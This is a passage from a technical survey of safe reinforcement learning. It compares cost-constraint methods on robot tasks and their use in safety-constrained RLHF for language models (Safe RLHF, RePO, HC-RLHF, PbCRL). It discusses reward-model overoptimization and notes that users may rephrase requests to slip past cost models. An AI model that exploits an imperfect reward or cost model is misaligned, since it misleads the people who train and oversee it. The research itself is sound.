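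Canary's main benefit is less noise. The relative variance of an estimated violation probability scales as 1/(pN), where p is the probability and N the number of episodes, and that of a CVaR estimate scales as 1/(εN). For Canary it scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If nearly every episode has some cost, Canary can use the whole batch. For the risky policy, f is 5%, so Canary has no advantage over CVaR at ε = 5%.

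Tangri and Calliess allowed the cost to exceed its limit in 2% of episodes and ran 30 seeds on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited battery, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. They gave CPO a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit, so that it also constrained the probability of exceeding the limit. Each entry gives the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, with the reward in parentheses.

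| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |
| CPO on violation probability | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% (1,321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.00) |

Canary kept the average below 2% on all three tasks, but it lost a lot of reward. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the target in as many runs as Canary (87%) and got more reward. Canary's final policies exceeded the Cantelli bound in every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal, so their safety came from the gap between that bound and the true probability.

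Canary's worst-case guarantee offers no help in these experiments because, like CPO's, it is infinite without discounting.

The same experiments show how inaccurate a normal distribution can be. On EcoAnt, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a violation would be about one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

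### Fitting the shape of the tail

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates the tail from the high-cost episodes themselves. Its method, EVO, collects episodes whose cost is above the average and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ_P)^(−1/ξ).

Here ξ controls how slowly the tail thins out and σ_P sets its scale. Extreme value theory shows that excesses over a sufficiently high threshold follow this distribution approximately, for a wide range of original distributions. EVO then takes a high quantile q of the fitted excesses and requires

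J^C + q ≤ d.

This is a safety margin that grows with the tail of the cost distribution. If q is 10 and the limit is 25, the expected cost must be at most 15. Every excess of the risky policy is 475, so any quantile of its excesses is also 475 and would bring the left side to 500. The steady policy has no excesses, so it needs no margin.

High-cost episodes are scarce, so EVO reuses old ones and multiplies their costs by the ratio of new to old action probabilities. This correction works better for estimating an average than for estimating a tail. For example, an old episode with a cost of 40 and a ratio of 0.5 enters the fit as a cost of 20, but under the new policy that episode would still cost 40 and would just happen less often. The average is also a low threshold for extreme value theory, and according to the paper, the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together.

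The experiments used six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. In the learning curves, EVO reached the limit quickly on the navigation tasks and then stayed within it, with returns similar to CPO's. In a test of how many samples the tail fit needed, 10 were enough on PointCircle, and on PointGoal EVO met the limit consistently with more than 20. But the curves show average cost, so "zero constraint violations" there means the average stayed below 25, not that every episode did.

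Its theoretical guarantee also concerns expected cost. The bound is CPO's minus q, so the next policy is feasible if q is at least as large as CPO's error term. At common discount factors, that term can exceed the cost limit. A q that large would make the stricter limit negative, and no policy could satisfy it if costs are non-negative.

### A budget for every episode

Sootla and colleagues aim higher with Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", which tries to keep every episode within the limit. The agent observes its remaining budget z, which starts at d and, without discounting, changes by

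z ← z − c

after each step with cost c. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the task reward. An agent with 20 units left can take a risk that the same agent should refuse with 2 left, even if nothing else in the state has changed.

With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite objective stays within its budget with probability one, but in practice the penalty has to be finite. In a test on the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and more. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. Sauté needs only a wrapper around the environment, so it works with any standard learning algorithm. A designer can also change the budget after training by changing the initial z. Sauté does not address violations during training.

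The table shows the results for Car Goal, where the limit was 20. A 90% quantile of 53 means that about one episode in ten had a cost of at least 53.

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
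| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the PID method met the limit on average, yet at least a tenth of their episodes had costs more than twice the limit. The PID method had a lower mean cost than CPO but a higher 99% quantile, so its rare disasters were worse. Sauté greatly reduced the tail but slightly lowered the task score. Some costly episodes remained, because if 99% of episodes had zero cost, a mean of 0.22 implies that the other 1% averaged about 22, just over the limit.

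This was a simplified task with one unsafe region in a fixed place. Tetteh and Fleming tried a similar budget on the standard PointGoal task, where the layout of hazards changes every episode. They also tried three other approaches, which used a prediction of whether the agent could stay safe, a multiplier driven by the worst recent episodes, and a critic that predicts the distribution of future cost. As the constraints became stricter, return fell toward zero while the worst-10% average stayed above about 130. They ran each configuration with only one seed, but all four approaches failed in the same way.

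On movement tasks with a speed limit, the tail of the cost distribution was much easier to control. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalizes the predicted average cost in the tail and explores actions that look promising for reward and cost. On the half-cheetah, it earned a reward of 2,868 with no cost in testing, while SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255 but had an average cost of 597 over its worst 10% of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On PointButton, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were safe and had a high return.

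### The case for expected cost

Some of the same experiments support constraining expected cost. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with a penalty on average predicted cost, the algorithm still kept the worst-10% average within the limit in every run on the half-cheetah and the hopper. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lower target for expected cost also kept the tail safe on movement tasks, though with one seed each. Lowering average cost may be enough to find a safe and rewarding way of moving where one exists.

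The mean is also usually easier to estimate. If episode costs follow a bell curve, estimating the 5% CVaR to a given accuracy takes about 6 times as many episodes as estimating the mean, and the 1% CVaR takes about 21 times as many. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that CVaR gradients can become noisier in proportion to 1/ε. Kim and Oh blame sampling noise for the unstable training of the two methods in their comparison that estimate CVaR directly from episodes.

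This advantage disappears when nearly all the cost comes from rare disasters. The risky policy's 5% CVaR is always 20 times its mean cost, so estimates of the two have the same relative error if the learner knows that ν = 0. Both estimates are zero when a batch contains no disaster, so switching from expected cost to CVaR does not remove the bias toward underestimating cost.

A designer can also keep the expected-cost constraint and change the cost. If the environment returns a cost of 1 when an episode's running total of the original cost first exceeds 100, and 0 at all other steps, then J^C is the probability of exceeding 100, and J^C ≤ 0.02 is a chance constraint. Existing methods apply directly once the running total is part of the state. A CVaR constraint is similar because, for a fixed ν, it only limits the expected value of max(0, C − ν).

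An indicator cost is nearly always zero. This sparsity may help explain why CPO with one ended above the 2% target on all three of Tangri and Calliess's tasks.

### Choosing a measure to fit the harm

Expected cost is a suitable measure of harms that add up over many episodes, such as electricity use or wear on a fleet of machines. Over a thousand episodes, the steady and risky policies each accumulate a cost of about 25,000. If only that total matters, they are equally bad, and a tail limit would rule out the risky policy for no benefit.

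A chance constraint suits a clear failure whose severity hardly varies. Chow and colleagues give the example of a robot hitting an obstacle, and Tangri and Calliess use a margin call, when a broker demands more money from an investor. Chow and colleagues do not discount the cost in this case, because a later failure is often as serious as an early one. CVaR is the better choice when the size of the loss matters as well as its frequency. For example, an investor who can survive a loss of 100 but not 500 should care about the difference, even if both are equally rare.

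A cost limit on every episode is appropriate when no number of good episodes can make up for a bad one, as in Sootla and colleagues' example of landing an aircraft. They say such a limit can be too strict for other uses. In their Safety Gym tasks, they fixed the positions of the hazards to avoid problems with no solution. If bad luck can exhaust the budget under every policy, the designer must decide how large a probability of failure to accept.

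## Cost limits in training language models, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have also applied the constrained problem to language models, with a cost that measures how harmful a reply is. The model is the policy and each reply is an episode. J^C is the average cost over the training prompts and the model's possible replies. A few lines of code can detect a collision in a robot simulation but not harmful text, so researchers train a network to predict how people would judge a reply.

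### Separate labels for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate good replies. Next, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred reply higher. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability

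σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and R is the score. A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% probability of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty on KL divergence from the first-stage model.

A single ranking of replies forces annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Their annotators therefore ranked each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labeled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or privacy violation. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared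 with 62% on a single overall ranking.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the harmlessness data train a cost model. The cost model learns to give the more harmful of two replies the higher cost C. It also learns from the safety labels by treating σ(C) as the probability that a reply is harmful. A cost of zero is therefore the boundary between safe and harmful replies, and a reply with a cost of 2 has an estimated 88% chance of being harmful.

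Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every reply. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. They train with PPO and a learned multiplier λ. Each update multiplies λ by exp(αλ(J^C − d)), which keeps λ positive but makes it slow to recover from a low value. With α = 0.04 and J^C − d = 5, one update raises λ by 22% if λ is 1, but by only 0.2% if λ is 0.01.

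### Three rounds of training

*BeaverTails* (2023), a paper about an earlier dataset of this kind, had already used a learned multiplier on Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions. The model's replies then had a lower cost and were more helpful, as measured by the cost and reward models.

Dai and colleagues started from the same model and ran three rounds. In each round they collected replies from the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still led to harmful replies.

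The share of replies to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to beating the original model in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

They also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and 5 or more sacrificed one aim for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better but still did worse than the learned multiplier, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. In theory, some fixed penalty should reach the same optimal value, so part of the learned multiplier's advantage may come from the experiment not testing the best fixed penalty, or from the multiplier adapting while the model is still changing.

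### When harmless replies offset harmful ones

In Safety Gym the lowest possible cost is zero, so a limit on the average also limits how often the cost can be high. Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so a limit on the average can let safe replies offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one reply with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second reply is harmful.

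Suppose every harmless reply has a cost of −5 and every harmful one has a cost of 5. A limit of 0 on the average cost allows half of all replies to be harmful, and a limit of −3 allows 20%. If the model then becomes more cautious on innocent prompts, so that harmless replies have a cost of −6, the share of harmful replies allowed under the limit of −3 rises to 27%.

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(0, C), so a harmless reply counts as zero no matter how cautious it is. The average of max(0, C) can be zero only if the model never gives a harmful reply. In each batch, harmless replies train the model only to be more helpful, while harmful replies train it on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

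No policy can bring the average of max(0, C) below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the usual theory of multipliers does not apply. In RePO, the multiplier λ never decreases, and it grows with every harmful reply until it reaches a preset cap. A model that samples from its full range of tokens also cannot meet the constraint exactly, because it gives every possible reply a nonzero probability.

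The table shows the results for Alpaca-7B and for Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from Meta. The figures in the first two columns come from the cost model, and those in the third come from GPT-4.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe replies, cost model | Safe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
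| Llama, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of the averaging problem. Its average cost is almost 7 below zero, but the same cost model rates nearly a quarter of its replies as harmful. RePO reduced that share to less than a tenth. It also made the replies slightly more helpful than before training, while Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

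GPT-4 rated far fewer replies safe than the cost model did. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-4 rated replies to mostly different prompts. But RePO and Safe RLHF both trained against the cost model that later scored their replies, so its scores probably overstate how safe those replies are. Even the cost model did not rate RePO's replies safe on every prompt.

### A guarantee for the average

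Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on average cost and address errors in estimating it. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. After training, it computes an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost on those prompts,

mean + t·s/√n,

where s/√n is the standard error over n prompts and t depends on the chosen confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. The probability of returning a model whose true average is above the limit is then at most a chosen number, such as 10%. Fresh prompts avoid the optimizer's selection bias, as long as the designer does not keep testing new models on the same prompts until one passes.

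With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the bound is 0.2 above the mean. During training, the method uses a much larger margin to make passing more likely, which would be about 6.9 with batches of 64 replies. This margin grows with the standard deviation, so it also discourages a mixture of very safe and harmful replies.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. The true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, just under the 10% that the method allows. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12. That test had only one run per limit, and Safe RLHF might also have passed if run with a similar margin. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's replies for harmlessness on 46 of 100 prompts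 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

The guarantee applies to the average output of the cost model, so it does not cover harm that the cost model misses. It also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

Another weakness of Chittepu and colleagues' method is that a cost limit of zero may not separate harmless replies from harmful ones, even if the model meets the limit with high confidence. They train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well.

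### Other variants and commercial practice

Several later methods change other parts of Safe RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets a minimum score for each of several preferences and aims for a guarantee on the latest policy instead of an average over training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost during text generation. The same paper describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean.

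Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extend the method to models that take images as well as text. Their dataset records preferences for helpfulness and safety separately, and grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Images can make a request more dangerous. On this dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe replies to 3.6% of the prompts as text alone and to 27.6% with the images.

Ji and colleagues found that training with the constraint was highly unstable. When a model stopped improving, they often could not tell whether the data, the settings or the constrained method was the cause. After they added what they call a budget bound to stabilize training, safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. A separate filter, which needs no constrained training, rejected unsafe replies and asked for new ones up to five times. It improved safety by an average of 40.9%, though the two safety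 figures may not be directly comparable.

Accounts of commercial practice are less clear. According to Dai and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2 with a weighting of reward and cost that developers adjusted by hand. Chittepu and colleagues list Llama 2 among the models trained with a safety model as a constraint. Neither paper reports that Meta set a limit on expected cost. Dai and colleagues also cite technical reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on using adversarial prompts in RLHF, which changes the training data but does not impose a cost limit.

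### Keeping reward models within their useful range

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and training can push its score beyond the range where the two agree. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges. Optimizing too far for the score of a reward model trained to imitate the gold-standard model can lower the gold-standard score.

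Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to prevent overoptimization. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of text quality in place of human ratings. As each reward rose, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

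The two rewards are correlated, so the best combination of scores differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. Moskovitz and colleagues found this combination by fitting a surface to the results of ten training runs. Their best method reverses the usual roles of the KL penalty and the reward by keeping the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each reward to equal its target. Its multipliers can be negative, so training can push a reward down as well as up.

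This method and a version that required each reward to reach at least its target scored highest. A third version, which maximized the rewards but kept them from exceeding their targets, did worse. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced the final quality. When training ran three times as long, the constrained model maintained its quality better than a model trained with fixed weights on the rewards.

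All these methods need some access to the true measure of quality, which for a real assistant means new human ratings. The experiment was also small and used two automatic rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model and used it as a baseline for its own approach.

The same problem affects cost models. A limit on expected cost gives some protection, because the multiplier falls once the average cost is below the limit, which weakens the incentive to lower the cost model's output further. A fixed penalty keeps the same incentive however low the average cost gets. RePO also removes the incentive once a reply's cost is below zero, but it gives no protection against a harmful reply that the cost model scores as harmless.

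### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to express safety requirements in reinforcement learning. They discussed critics' objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. According to this objection, a designer who cannot write a correct reward function may not be able to write a correct cost function either, and mistakes in the cost function would also produce unsafe agents.

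They replied that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjectured that a separate cost would be easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

Safe RLHF supports the first part of the reply, since the annotators agreed more often when they judged harm separately. But a limit on expected cost depends on how bad each outcome is, and the comparisons used to learn the cost mainly show which outcome is worse. Suppose three episodes have costs of −1, −1 and 1.5. Their average is −0.17, which meets a limit of zero. If the third cost were 4, the ranking and the safety labels would be the same, but the average would be 0.67, which exceeds the limit. A limit on every episode would avoid this problem, because it depends only on whether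 each cost is above zero.

The standard Bradley–Terry model underestimates costs, which leads policies to exceed the limit. Li and colleagues measured by how much, using robot simulations where the true cost is known. Their method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" that trains the cost model to assign unsafe episodes a cost above a positive number δ, rather than just above zero. If the model predicts a cost of 0.5 for an unsafe episode, the safety label pushes that prediction up about 1.6 times as strongly with δ = 1 as with δ = 0. The next table compares three ways of learning the cost with training on the true cost. Each entry gives the return, with the true cost in parentheses.

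| Cost used in training | Goal, limit 20 | Push, limit 35 | Button, limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.5 (20.7) | 4.8 (36.2) | 9.0 (38.3) |
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 24.3 (27.0) | 4.1 (41.9) | 9.0 (50.8) |
| RLSF, learned safe/unsafe cost | 5.8 (8.2) | 1.1 (20.1) | −2.0 (4.3) |
| PbCRL | 23.4 (18.5) | 3.2 (34.9) | 8.7 (37.5) |

The standard model led to policies that exceeded the cost limit on five of six tasks, while PbCRL stayed within it on all six. Setting the dead zone to δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. PbCRL won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons, and Safe RLHF won 76.5%.

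These results show that a cost learned from preferences can come close to a known cost when the feedback is reliable. PbCRL assumes consistent, noise-free feedback, but the annotators in Safe RLHF disagreed on about a third of harmlessness rankings.

The evidence on reusing cost models is mixed. A cost model built for Alpaca was also useful for Llama 3.2 3B. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama with it, the share of replies that GPT-4 judged safe rose from 22% to 69%. In the robot simulations, Li and colleagues trained a cost model only on old data, and the true cost on the goal task reached 22.7, above the limit of 20. When they added new labels during training, the cost was 18.5. The learned cost therefore needed updating as the policy changed, even on a single task. Neither experiment tested the reuse that Ray and colleagues had in mind, in which an agent learns a rule in one task and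 follows it in another.
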